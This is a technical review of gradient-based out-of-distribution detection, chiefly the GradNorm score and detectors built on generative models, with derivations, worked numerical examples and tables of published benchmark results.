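| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 92.8% | 94.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 83.7% | 83.8% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 82.9% | 83.0% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The gradient detector did best when the datasets looked very different from each other. On TinyImageNet, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 6.5 points lower than that of the Mahalanobis score.

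The follow-up used five-fold cross-validation and added harder OOD sets. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the gradient detector reached 85.8% on a ResNet and 82.1% on a DenseNet. Maximum softmax probability, which needs neither gradients nor OOD training data, reached 87.7% and 87.9%. Image preparation also affected the results, as replacing the usual resized LSUN images with a corrected version lowered the detector's AUROC on the ResNet from 99.9% to 92.2%.

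The detector also responded strongly to changes that leave an image's class intact. Lee and AlRegib trained it to separate clean CIFAR-10 images from copies with noise, blur, snow or other corruptions, and its AUROC was at least 99.7% for every corruption, even at the mildest of five severity levels. These copies are still ID by the label-based definition in the first section. On a traffic-sign dataset, its AUROC was 50.2%, about chance, for the mildest noise and 94.8% for the strongest.

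Lee and colleagues tested whether the all-ones label was necessary. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, replacing it with the predicted class lowered AUROC from 99.90% to 99.84% on SVHN and from 96.9% to 95.1% on resized ImageNet images. Backpropagating the largest logit, with no label, gave 99.85% and 95.9%. The all-ones label, which the novelty argument relies on, therefore contributed little when a trained detector used the norms.

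### A detector trained on its own test distribution

Huang and colleagues objected that the detector trains on the same OOD datasets it has to detect. The images differ between training and test, but the detector can still learn features specific to SVHN or LSUN that would not help it detect an unfamiliar dataset after deployment. ODIN also used OOD images, but only to choose two settings, while this method fits a whole classifier to them.

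In a related experiment, Lee and colleagues trained the detector on images altered by one adversarial attack, a change designed to fool a classifier, and tested whether it transferred to six others. On the ResNet, it recognised five of them with AUROCs between 90% and 98%. On the sixth, an attack based on negative images, its AUROC was 60.5%, compared with 90.2% for a detector trained on that attack. Lee and colleagues did not report the corresponding test for OOD datasets, such as training the detector on SVHN and testing it on LSUN.

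Huang and colleagues retrained the detector with uniform random noise instead of real OOD images to compare the method with GradNorm. The classifier was a large ResNet trained on ImageNet, and the four OOD sets contained plants and animals (iNaturalist), scenes (SUN and Places) and textures.

| OOD set | FPR95, detector trained on noise | FPR95, GradNorm | AUROC, detector trained on noise | AUROC, GradNorm |
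|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 75.49% | 50.03% | 72.30% | 90.33% |
| SUN | 73.82% | 46.48% | 82.61% | 89.03% |
| Places | 87.90% | 60.86% | 74.00% | 84.82% |
| Textures | 43.39% | 61.42% | 84.16% | 81.07% |
| Average | 70.15% | 54.70% | 78.27% | 86.31% |

On average, the retrained detector performed about as well as maximum softmax probability on the same network, with a somewhat better FPR95 and a slightly worse AUROC. On Textures, however, it had a lower FPR95 than GradNorm and every other baseline in the paper. Close-up textures may resemble random noise more than photographs of plants or rooms do, which would make noise a better substitute for textures.

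The re-run removes the unfair advantage, but it replaces the OOD data only with noise, which is an extreme choice. A boundary that separates photographs from noise can lie almost anywhere between the two, so it may not separate one collection of photographs from another. More realistic replacements might have given better results.

### From classifiers to generative models

Generative models avoid the missing-label problem because they learn a probability density p_θ(x) over the inputs. Training raises the log-likelihood, log p_θ(x), of the training data. For any input x, a detector can compute the gradient of log p_θ(x) with respect to the parameters θ without choosing a target.

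Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, motivate this approach by analogy with linear regression. An outlier in the training data can pull the fitted line strongly towards itself, while an ordinary point has little influence. Similarly, they expect a trained generative model's gradients to be small on familiar inputs and large on unfamiliar ones.

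Training does not guarantee that familiar inputs have small gradients. At a maximum of the total log-likelihood, the gradients of the training examples sum to zero, but each one can still be large. Suppose the model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and a learned mean μ, and the training data consist of equal numbers of points at −10 and 10. The best mean is 0. The gradient with respect to μ is x − μ, so its size is 10 at every training point. At a new input x = 0, which is unlike any of the training points, the gradient is 0. It is more reasonable to expect small gradients on familiar inputs when the model fits the data well.

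### Why the parameter gradient survives a change of input coordinates

Input gradients depend on the units of the input, as the previous section explained, and so does the density. The parameter gradient does not. Let t = T(x) be a smooth, invertible change of coordinates. The density in the new coordinates is

p_θ(t) = p_θ(x) / |det ∂T/∂x|,

where the determinant measures how much T stretches volumes near x. Taking logarithms gives

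log p_θ(t) = log p_θ(x) − log |det ∂T/∂x|.

The last term can differ for every input, so it can change which of two inputs has the higher density. But it does not contain θ, and differentiating with respect to θ removes it:

∇_θ log p_θ(t) = ∇_θ log p_θ(x).

For example, under a Gaussian with mean μ = 1 and variance 1, the input x = 3 has density 0.054. The input gradient has size 2, and the parameter gradient, x − μ, is also 2. Halving the unit of measurement turns the input into t = 6. This halves the density to 0.027 and the size of the input gradient to 1, but the derivative with respect to μ is still 2.

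Realistic changes of coordinates can have a large effect on the density. Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and value, which changed the log-density by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per pixel value. For some images, this change was larger than the average difference of 1.07 bits that an earlier study of Glow had found between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

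The result applies to one model expressed in two coordinate systems. A neural network trained from scratch on hue, saturation and value would generally learn a different distribution, with different gradients. The proof also requires T to be fixed, because a transformation that depended on θ would contribute to the gradient.

### The Fisher information metric

The parameter gradient still depends on the units of the parameters. In the Gaussian example, describing the model by φ = 2μ instead of μ halves the gradient from 2 to 1, although the distribution has not changed. The Fisher information metric corrects for this by comparing each gradient with the gradients that the model's own samples produce. Writing g(x) for ∇_θ log p_θ(x), the squared size of the gradient is

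‖g(x)‖²_F = g(x)ᵀ F⁻¹ g(x), with F = E[g(y) g(y)ᵀ],

where y is a random sample from the model. With a single parameter, this is the squared gradient divided by its average. For μ it is 2²/1 = 4, and for φ it is 1²/0.25 = 4.

The metric also prevents parameters with large gradients from hiding unusual gradients in the others. Suppose two weights have uncorrelated gradients with typical sizes of 100 and 0.1, and an input produces gradients of 80 and 1. The L2 norm is about 80, slightly below normal. The Fisher metric gives (80/100)² + (1/0.1)² = 100.6, compared with an average of 2, because the second gradient is ten times its usual size.

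C. R. Rao introduced this quantity in 1948 as a test statistic. If the parameters are maximum-likelihood estimates, it follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with one degree of freedom per parameter. A detector often has only one input, so this result can indicate what values to expect but cannot supply an exact threshold.

The full matrix F is too large to use. Dauncey and colleagues trained a version of Glow with about 44 million parameters, for which F would take up some 7,700 terabytes. Practical methods therefore simplify it:

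- The identity matrix reduces the metric to the ordinary squared L2 norm and applies no correction.
- A diagonal matrix has one scale for each parameter but ignores correlations. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022) use this in *Model-Agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Combined Statistical Tests*, with a small constant added to avoid dividing by values near zero. According to Dauncey and colleagues, the constant can erase the contribution of layers with very small gradients.
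- EKFAC, an approximation from research on optimisation, also accounts for correlations between parameters in the same layer. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) apply it layer by layer in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* and take the largest result from selected layers.
- A single scale for each layer is the simplification that Dauncey and colleagues chose.

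To justify their choice, they estimated parts of F for two Glow layers from 1,024 samples. On average, the diagonal entries were about five times as large as the others. This only partly supports the choice. Each row has only one diagonal entry, so in a layer with thousands of weights the smaller entries can still matter together. Using a single scale per layer also assumes that the diagonal entries are all equal, which their larger size does not show.

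### Layer norms as a profile of familiar images

Dauncey and colleagues found that gradient norms differed by orders of magnitude between layers of the same model, so an overall norm mostly reflects the few layers with the largest gradients. Neighbouring layers had strongly correlated norms, but the correlation fell quickly with distance, so distant layers provided partly separate information.

Their detector first computes the squared L2 norm fⱼ of the gradient in each layer j for a set of ID images kept out of training. It records the mean mⱼ and standard deviation sⱼ of log fⱼ. For a test image, the OOD score is, up to a constant,

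Σⱼ [ (log fⱼ − mⱼ)² / (2sⱼ²) + log sⱼ ].

Multiplying all the weights in a layer by a constant shifts every log fⱼ for that layer by the same amount, so the score stays the same. The score also treats unusually small gradients like unusually large ones. If the mean for a layer is 4 and the standard deviation is 0.5, values of 3 and 5 both add 2 to the squared term. In the example with training points at −10 and 10, a gradient of 0 would count as abnormal. The method started from the novelty argument, but it only needs gradients on unfamiliar images to differ from the usual ones.

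Dauncey and colleagues trained a Glow model and a diffusion model on each of five datasets: SVHN, CelebA, CIFAR-10, traffic signs (GTSRB) and small ImageNet photographs (ImageNet32). For each model, they used the other four datasets as OOD data. A diffusion model generates images by gradually removing noise. Computing its full likelihood took about a minute per image, so they used only the term for the last denoising step. They compared the layer norms with the typicality test, which flags images whose log-likelihood is unusually high or low. The table shows AUROCs for single images, averaged over the four OOD sets.

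| Training data | Glow, typicality | Glow, layer norms | Diffusion, typicality | Diffusion, layer norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 97.6% | 97.5% | 98.1% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 84.8% | 98.0% | 83.2% | 97.6% |
| GTSRB | 61.1% | 94.8% | 50.3% | 66.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.6% | 72.1% | 67.1% | 56.5% |
| ImageNet32 | 53.7% | 63.4% | 53.5% | 50.1% |

With Glow, the layer norms did better on 17 of the 20 pairs of datasets. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, their AUROC was 87%, while the raw density of the Glow model that Grathwohl and colleagues tested reached only 5%. With diffusion models, neither method was consistently better. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that Glow may benefit from having 1,353 layers, compared with 276 in the diffusion model.

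Both methods struggled when the training data were varied. The Glow model trained on ImageNet32 had an AUROC of only 30% on CelebA, which means the detector usually scored faces as more normal than new ImageNet32 images. Dauncey and colleagues question whether a model trained on such broad data should reject other natural photographs, since CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32 don't clearly differ in what they depict.

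Testing five images together made detection easier. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC on CelebA rose from 52% to 95%. This requires all five images to come from the same source, which is not always a safe assumption in practice.

### Detection with partly trained models

The novelty argument assumes that training has finished, because only then should familiar inputs require little change. *OOD Detection with Immature Models* (Montazeran and Köthe, 2025) tested the same layer-norm score on Glow models at earlier stages of training, treating 250 epochs (passes through the training data) as full training. The table averages the paper's single-image AUROCs over the four OOD sets and adds the corresponding results from Dauncey and colleagues.

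| Training data | Early epoch reported | Early model | Fully trained model | Fully trained model, Dauncey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10 | 97.5% | 92.3% | 97.5% |
| CelebA | 50 | 98.3% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 67.9% | 65.3% | 72.1% |
| GTSRB | 150 | 93.6% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| ImageNet32 | 40 | 97.4% | 100.0% | 63.4% |

Early stopping helped most for the model trained on SVHN. It made the ImageNet32 model worse, because that model's AUROC on SVHN images was 89.5% at epoch 40 and 99.9% after full training. For the CIFAR-10 model, the average combines an improvement on CelebA (54% with early stopping, 41% without) and a decline on ImageNet32 (59% with, 70% without).

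In a separate test on black-and-white images of characters and clothing, a model trained for a single epoch on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, perfectly separated Omniglot images from three other datasets. Montazeran and Köthe conclude that detection depends mainly on simple properties such as colour and texture, which a model learns early. The result also weakens the original explanation for these scores, because a model that has barely started training may still need large updates for familiar images. The detector can work anyway, as long as those updates have a recognisable pattern across the layers.

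The practical benefit of early stopping is uncertain. The reported epoch varies with the training set and with the number of images tested together, and Montazeran and Köthe do not explain how to choose it without OOD data. If the choice depends on the test results, it favours the early models.

The ImageNet32 results also conflict with the earlier study. For fully trained Glow models and single images, Montazeran and Köthe report an AUROC of 99.98% on CelebA, while Dauncey and colleagues found 30%. On CIFAR-10, the figures are 99.96% and 44%. The near-perfect separation of two collections of everyday photographs could come from differences in how the images were prepared. Dauncey and colleagues warn that even the choice of resizing algorithm can greatly affect such results. Neither paper tests that explanation for ImageNet32.

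## GradNorm in 2021: definition, derivation and a worked example

In GradNorm, a large parameter gradient is a sign of a familiar input, the reverse of Lee and AlRegib's rule. Huang and colleagues compute the gradient for a training step that would push the network's prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes. They expected this gradient to be large on familiar images, where the network usually gives most of the probability to one class. On unfamiliar images, the prediction should already be closer to uniform, so the gradient should be smaller.

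### Definition and algorithm

Let u be the uniform distribution, which gives each of the C classes probability 1/C, and let p be the network's softmax output. The KL divergence from u to p is

D(u‖p) = −log C − (1/C) Σₖ log pₖ.

It is zero when p is uniform and grows as any class's probability approaches zero. The GradNorm score is the L1 norm of its gradient with respect to W, the weight matrix of the last layer:

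S(x) = ‖∂D(u‖p)/∂W‖₁.

Huang and colleagues define the score for any set of weights and any norm. They chose the last layer and the L1 norm because this combination gave the best average AUROC in their tests. The algorithm has five steps:

1. The network processes x and produces the feature vector h and the logits.
2. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities p.
3. The detector computes the cross-entropy between the uniform target and p, which has the same gradient as the KL divergence.
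4. It backpropagates this loss to the last layer's weights and adds up the absolute values of the derivatives.
5. It accepts x as ID if the sum is at least γ, and flags it as OOD otherwise.

GradNorm is a post-hoc method and needs no OOD examples.

Scores from different implementations can differ by a constant factor. The Python library Detectors adds the losses for the C possible labels instead of averaging them, so its scores are C times as large. The ranking of inputs is the same, but a threshold chosen for one version would not work for the other.

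### Deriving the formula

The logarithm of a softmax probability is log pₖ = fₖ − log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). Substituting this into the KL divergence gives

D(u‖p) = −log C − (1/C) Σₖ fₖ + log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

The derivative of the last term with respect to fₖ is pₖ, so

∂D/∂fₖ = pₖ − 1/C.

The last layer computes fₖ = Σⱼ Wⱼₖhⱼ + bₖ, where bₖ is a bias. Changing the weight Wⱼₖ by a small amount therefore changes fₖ by hⱼ times that amount and leaves the other logits alone. By the chain rule,

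∂D/∂Wⱼₖ = hⱼ (pₖ − 1/C).

In matrix form, the gradient is the outer product h(p − u)ᵀ, a table of every feature multiplied by every class error. Its L1 norm splits into two factors:

S(x) = Σⱼ Σₖ |hⱼ| |pₖ − 1/C| = (Σⱼ |hⱼ|) × (Σₖ |pₖ − 1/C|) = U × V.

The feature factor, U = ‖h‖₁, measures the total strength of the features, and the output factor, V, measures how far the prediction is from uniform. A forward pass gives both factors, so calculating the score doesn't require backpropagation.

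The score excludes the last layer's biases. The derivative for bias bₖ is pₖ − 1/C, which is not multiplied by a feature, so including the biases would change the score from UV to (U + 1)V.

Any entrywise Lq norm factors in the same way. Each entry of the gradient has absolute value |hⱼ| |pₖ − 1/C|, so raising these values to the power q, summing over j and k, and taking the q-th root gives ‖h‖_q × ‖p − u‖_q. As q goes to infinity, the norm approaches the largest absolute value of any entry, which is the largest |hⱼ| times the largest |pₖ − 1/C|. If the top class has a probability above 2/C, the second factor is the maximum softmax probability minus 1/C.

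The order of averaging and taking the norm also matters. GradNorm takes the L1 norm of the average of the C gradients that the network would produce if each class in turn were the correct label. If a detector instead took the L1 norm for each label and then averaged the norms, its score would depend on ‖h‖₁ alone. For label y, the absolute errors sum to 2(1 − p_y), and the average of these sums over all labels is 2(1 − 1/C), whatever the prediction. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give sums of 0.2, 1.9 and 1.9, while probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 give sums of 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5. The average is 1.33 in both cases.

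### Why the output factor saturates

Igoe and colleagues point out that the output factor, V, is a standard measure of distance between distributions. The total variation distance between p and u is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of classes. It equals ½ Σₖ |pₖ − 1/C|, so V is twice the total variation distance. For p = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the set containing only the first class gives the largest difference. Its probability is 0.9 under p and 0.333 under u, so the total variation distance is 0.567 and V is 1.133.

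Only classes with probabilities above 1/C contribute to the total variation distance, and V can be written as

V = 2 Σ (pₖ − 1/C), summed over the classes with pₖ > 1/C.

V reaches its maximum, 2(1 − 1/C), when one class has all the probability. With many classes, V gets close to this maximum even for predictions far from certain. The table shows this for a network with 1,000 classes that divides its probability equally among some of them and gives the rest zero.

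| Number of classes sharing the probability | Maximum softmax probability | V |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.998 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 1.996 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 1.980 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 1.800 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0 |

Halving the top probability from 1 to 0.5 lowers V by only 0.1%. V can therefore separate a confident prediction from one spread over hundreds of classes, but it barely distinguishes certainty from an even split between two breeds of dog. When two inputs both have V near its maximum, which one scores higher depends on their features.

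The KL divergence has no upper limit. If the top class has probability 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999 and the other 999 classes share the rest equally, the divergence is 2.29, 4.59 or 6.89, while V is 1.798, 1.978 or 1.996. The gradient norm therefore varies with confidence quite differently from the loss it comes from. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, GradNorm detected OOD images better than the divergence did.

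### A worked example with three classes

Suppose a classifier has three features and three classes. An ID image produces features h = (2, 1, 0) and probabilities p = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The class errors, pₖ − 1/3, are 0.567, −0.283 and −0.283, and multiplying them by the features gives the gradient:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 (h = 2) | 1.133 | −0.567 | −0.567 |
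| Feature 2 (h = 1) | 0.567 | −0.283 | −0.283 |
| Feature 3 (h = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The absolute values add up to 3.40, which matches U × V = 3 × 1.133.

The next table compares this image with three OOD images. One has weaker features and an uncertain prediction. The other two have the same probabilities as the ID image but different features. This is possible if the gaps between the logits depend on the features only through h₁ − 2h₂, which is 0 for the ID image and these two OOD images, and −1.5 for the uncertain one. The last column uses the predicted class as the target instead of the uniform distribution.

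| Image | Features | Probabilities | U | V | GradNorm | Norm with predicted class as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | (2, 1, 0) | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 3 | 1.133 | 3.40 | 0.6 |
| OOD, uncertain | (0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) | 2 | 0.167 | 0.33 | 2.4 |
| OOD, confident, weak features | (0, 0, 1) | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 1 | 1.133 | 1.13 | 0.2 |
| OOD, confident, strong features | (0, 0, 4) | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 4 | 1.133 | 4.53 | 0.8 |

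With a threshold of 3, GradNorm correctly accepts the ID image and flags the uncertain OOD image. It also flags the confident OOD image with weak features, which maximum softmax probability could not separate from the ID image because both have a confidence of 0.9. GradNorm wrongly accepts the confident OOD image with strong features. That image scores 4.53, higher than the ID image, so no threshold could accept the ID image and reject this one.

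### How the target reverses the direction

If the target is the predicted class, the error is pₖ − 1 for that class and pₖ for every other class. The absolute errors sum to 2(1 − p_max), where p_max is the maximum softmax probability, and the L1 norm becomes

‖h‖₁ × 2(1 − p_max).

This output factor shrinks as confidence rises, while GradNorm's grows. In the example, the ID image's norm falls from 3.40 to 0.6 and the uncertain OOD image's rises from 0.33 to 2.4, so the order reverses. Huang and colleagues saw the same reversal in their measurements and attribute it to the training objective. Training minimises the cross-entropy with the correct label, and on most ID images the network predicts that label, so the remaining gradient is small.

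Reversing the sign of the predicted-class norm does not recover GradNorm, because both scores multiply their output factor by ‖h‖₁. If the predicted class is the only one with a probability above 1/C, the two output factors always add up to 2(1 − 1/C), so without ‖h‖₁ either could replace the other after a change of sign. Strong features and a confident prediction both raise GradNorm, which uses a uniform target. When the target is the predicted class, strong features still raise the norm but a confident prediction lowers it, so the two effects partly cancel if ID images have both.

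The confident OOD image with weak features has a predicted-class norm of 0.2, below the ID image's 0.6. A detector that treats small norms as a sign of familiar input would accept this image because of its weak features, which are what let GradNorm flag it. This may be one reason Huang and colleagues found heavy overlap between ID and OOD images when they used the predicted class.

Huang et al. also argue that the uniform target is better because it accounts for uncertainty across all classes. The formulas support this when several classes have probabilities above 1/C, since V depends on all of those probabilities and p_max is only the largest. When only one class is above 1/C, the uniform target adds no information about the output beyond p_max.

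### What GradNorm assumes about unfamiliar inputs

GradNorm works if OOD inputs have weaker features than ID inputs, flatter predictions, or both. The score is the product of the two factors, so a large enough difference in one can make up for a difference in the wrong direction in the other. Igoe and colleagues note that the argument for GradNorm depends on OOD predictions having high entropy, with probability spread over many classes. The confident predictions on noise and house numbers in the first section show that networks do not always behave this way. On such inputs, detection depends on the features.

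V has a maximum but U does not, so a low U can guarantee that an input is flagged even when V is high. With three classes, V is never more than 1.333, so GradNorm with a threshold of 3 flags any input with ‖h‖₁ below 2.25, however confident the prediction. An uncertain input is not certain to be flagged unless its prediction is exactly uniform, because a large enough U can raise the score to the threshold. An input with the uncertain probabilities from the example would pass if its features summed to 18 or more.

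Cross-entropy training may explain why ID inputs have strong features. Once the network classifies an image correctly, scaling up the image's features widens the gaps between the logits and lowers the loss further. This applies only to training images and others with similar features. An OOD image that contains many of the patterns the network learned could activate the same features just as strongly. Huang and colleagues measured both factors on ImageNet and found that they tended to be smaller for OOD images, which supports the assumption but does not prove it.

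The assumption can fail completely for inputs very far from the training data. In the theorem of Hein and colleagues from the first section, the gaps between a ReLU network's logits grow without limit as the input is scaled up. The features must also grow without limit, because the last layer is linear. V then approaches its maximum while U keeps rising, so GradNorm scores the input as increasingly familiar. Bounded pixel values limit this effect for images.

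The score also depends on the scale of each feature, which can change without affecting the network's predictions. If a feature comes directly from a ReLU unit, multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by 4 makes the feature four times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by 4 restores the original logits. In the example, rescaling the third feature this way changes the OOD image's features from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 4) and raises its GradNorm score from 1.13 to 4.53. The ID image's score stays at 3.40 because its third feature is 0. GradNorm therefore detects the OOD image only in the original network, although the two networks give identical predictions on every input. GradNorm has no correction like that of Dauncey and colleagues, who compared each layer's gradient with its usual size.

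### The limits of low and high temperature

Huang and colleagues also define GradNorm with a temperature T, which divides the logits before softmax. Write pₖ(T) for the resulting probabilities. The chain rule adds a factor of 1/T, so the score becomes

S(x; T) = (1/T) ‖h‖₁ Σₖ |pₖ(T) − 1/C|.

The factor 1/T is the same for every input and does not affect the ranking. Temperature changes the ranking only through the probabilities.

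As T approaches 0, softmax gives all the probability to the class with the largest logit, barring ties. V then equals 2(1 − 1/C) for every input, so only ‖h‖₁ distinguishes one input from another. The ImageNet results fit this limit, with an average AUROC of 74.7% at T = 0.0625, compared with 74.65% for the feature factor alone.

At high temperatures, every fₖ/T is small and exp(fₖ/T) is approximately 1 + fₖ/T. Writing f̄ for the average logit, the probabilities are

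pₖ(T) ≈ (1/C) (1 + (fₖ − f̄)/T).

The uniform part cancels when 1/C is subtracted, which leaves

S(x; T) ≈ (1/(CT²)) ‖h‖₁ Σₖ |fₖ − f̄|.

The ranking therefore depends on the feature factor times the spread of the logits around their average. In the example, the ID image's logits could be 2.89, 0 and 0, with a spread of 3.85, and the uncertain OOD image's logits could be 0.47, 0.34 and 0, with a spread of 0.54. The table shows the quantity that determines the ranking at each temperature.

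| Image | T near 0: U | T = 1: U × V | High T: U × spread of logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 3 | 3.40 | 11.6 |
| OOD, uncertain | 2 | 0.33 | 1.1 |
| OOD, confident, weak features | 1 | 1.13 | 3.9 |
| OOD, confident, strong features | 4 | 4.53 | 15.4 |

At a temperature near 0, the uncertain OOD image ranks above the confident one with weak features, because its flat prediction no longer lowers its score. At T = 1 and at high temperatures, the uncertain image has the lowest score. The confident OOD image with strong features has the highest score at every temperature.

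A high temperature keeps the output factor from saturating. Suppose two inputs to a ten-class network each have one nonzero logit, 10 for the first and 20 for the second. At T = 1, both have V of almost exactly 1.8. Their logits have spreads of 18 and 36, so at high temperatures the second input scores twice as high if the feature factors are equal. But the spread of the logits also depends on the size of the features. In a last layer without biases, doubling h doubles every logit and therefore quadruples the high-temperature score.

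Huang and colleagues found that T = 1 gave the best average AUROC. They attribute the decline at high temperatures to V approaching 0, which would make ID and OOD inputs harder to distinguish. This explanation is incomplete, because dividing all scores by the same large number would leave the AUROC unchanged. A different reason follows from the formula. As T rises, the ranking by total variation distance gradually becomes a ranking by the spread of the logits. Once that change is complete, raising the temperature further should have no effect, and the measured average was 76.8% at both T = 512 and T = 1,024.

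### Other methods called GradNorm

An older, unrelated method has the same name. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues introduced it in *GradNorm* (2017) for training networks that perform several tasks at once, such as estimating depth and labelling objects in the same image. A task whose loss produces large gradients can dominate the training of the weights that all the tasks share. Their algorithm rescales each task's loss during training so that the tasks learn at similar rates. Their name is short for "gradient normalization", while in OOD detection it means "gradient norm". Cockpit, a library for monitoring training, also has a GradNorm class, which records the norm of the average gradient over a batch of training examples.

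The name causes more serious confusion within OOD detection. PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnorm* uses the name GradNorm for a simplified version of Lee and AlRegib's detector. This version uses the all-ones label, sums the squared L2 norms of the gradients for all the network's parameters and treats a large total as a sign of an OOD input. According to the documentation, without the original method's trained second network, AUROC is about 50% when the ID and OOD datasets are similarly complex.

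The library's GradNorm applies binary cross-entropy to softmax probabilities, whereas Lee and AlRegib's loss uses a separate sigmoid for each class. With an all-ones label, the terms for absent classes vanish and the loss becomes −Σₖ log pₖ. Apart from a constant, this is C times the KL divergence in Huang and colleagues' 2021 GradNorm, but the library treats a large gradient as a sign of unfamiliar input, while Huang and colleagues treat it as a sign of familiar input. If the library used only the last layer's weights, the ID image in the example would score 21.7 and the uncertain OOD image 0.16, so the detector would rank the ID image as less familiar. Gradients from earlier layers can change this result.

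Igoe and colleagues likewise describe Lee and AlRegib's loss as a cross-entropy with a uniform distribution, which is accurate if the all-ones label is used with softmax but not if it is used with sigmoids.

PyTorch-OOD implements the 2021 score as GradNormKL, which returns the negative of the norm because the library uses higher scores to indicate OOD inputs. *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnormkl* gives the derivative for each logit as pₖ − 1/C, which matches the definition, but the code again applies binary cross-entropy to softmax probabilities. With a target of 1/C, the terms in log(1 − pₖ) no longer vanish, so the derivative differs from pₖ − 1/C. In the example, the sum of absolute errors is 2.21 instead of 1.13 for the ID image and 0.24 instead of 0.17 for the uncertain OOD image. These two images keep their order, but the first value nearly doubles while the second rises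 by about 40%, so the code can rank other pairs of inputs differently from the published formula.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes GradNorm as the norm of the input gradient at the predicted label. It also reverses the score's direction, treating larger values as a sign of OOD inputs. Applying that rule to the gradient defined in Huang's paper would rank the example's ID image as less familiar than the uncertain OOD image.

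## How GradNorm performed: the 2021 experiments and later independent tests

GradNorm made far fewer errors than earlier scores when Huang and colleagues tested it on a network trained on ImageNet-1k. Later researchers found that it had a similar advantage on some networks but failed completely on others.

### The ImageNet experiment

The main network was a ResNetv2-101, a 101-layer image classifier that Google had trained on ImageNet-1k and released. The four OOD sets shared no classes with ImageNet. Three had 10,000 images each, taken from iNaturalist, SUN and Places, and the fourth had all 5,640 images from Textures. Every detector used the same network. The table gives averages over the four sets.

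| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.96% | 79.29% |
| ODIN (temperature scaling only) | 72.99% | 82.56% |
| Energy | 71.03% | 82.74% |
| Mahalanobis | 81.69% | 62.02% |
| GradNorm | 54.70% | 86.31% |

GradNorm did better than energy on all four sets, with an FPR95 lower by 12 points (Places) to 19 points (Textures). The Mahalanobis score had a lower FPR95 than GradNorm on Textures, 52.23% against 61.42%, but a worse AUROC. The Mahalanobis score models the features with one Gaussian per class, which Huang and colleagues suggest works less well with a thousand classes.

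GradNorm improved on the energy score by 16.3 points in FPR95 but only 3.6 points in AUROC. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, it still accepted more than half of the OOD images.

On a second ImageNet network, DenseNet-121, GradNorm had an average FPR95 of 41.00%, compared with 51.29% for energy. Their AUROCs were close, at 88.07% for GradNorm and 87.30% for energy, and energy did better on Places.

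### CIFAR results in 2021

Huang and colleagues also trained a small network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100.

| ID | OOD | FPR95, energy | FPR95, GradNorm | AUROC, energy | AUROC, GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 49.80% | 17.76% | 91.97% | 96.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, cropped | 3.86% | 0.23% | 99.03% | 99.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 46.48% | 57.85% | 90.55% | 85.20% |
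| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 58.67% | 37.71% | 88.79% | 90.76% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 89.03% | 76.77% | 76.42% | 79.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, cropped | 21.90% | 1.12% | 95.90% | 99.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | Places365 | 82.55% | 88.74% | 72.98% | 65.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 88.81% | 57.75% | 66.74% | 81.83% |

GradNorm had the best averages of the five methods on both networks. But on Places365, its AUROC was lower than energy's and even slightly lower than that of maximum softmax probability, which reached 85.99% with CIFAR-10 and 69.05% with CIFAR-100. None of these OOD sets was near-OOD, and the experiments did not include the harder test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

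### Which layers to use

Huang and colleagues then varied one part of the method at a time, using the ImageNet network and the same four OOD sets. They first changed which weights contribute to the norm. The network has four blocks of layers between its input and its last layer.

| Weights included | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 54.70% | 86.31% |
| Fourth block | 65.07% | 85.11% |
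| Third block | 71.73% | 78.11% |
| Second block | 74.34% | 76.63% |
| First block | 73.52% | 76.41% |
| All weights in the network | 69.35% | 81.14% |

Gradients from the last layer alone gave the best detection, and adding gradients from other layers made it worse. The last layer is also the only one whose gradient norm can be computed from a forward pass, without backpropagation.

Gradients from earlier layers may still contain extra information. The norm for the whole network adds up absolute values without adjusting for the size of each layer, so a layer with many weights or large gradients can outweigh the last one. Scaling each layer separately, as Dauncey and colleagues later did for generative models, might have produced a different result.

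### Uniform target or predicted class

With the predicted class as the target, ID images have smaller gradients than OOD images, so Huang and colleagues reversed the sign of the norm before comparing the two versions. The uniform target still did much better. On SUN, its FPR95 was 48.35 points lower, which puts the predicted-class version at about 94.8%, close to the 95% a random score would get.

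The wrong sign therefore doesn't fully explain the failure. As the worked example in the previous section showed, strong features and a confident prediction push the predicted-class norm in opposite directions, and the two effects may have nearly cancelled on SUN.

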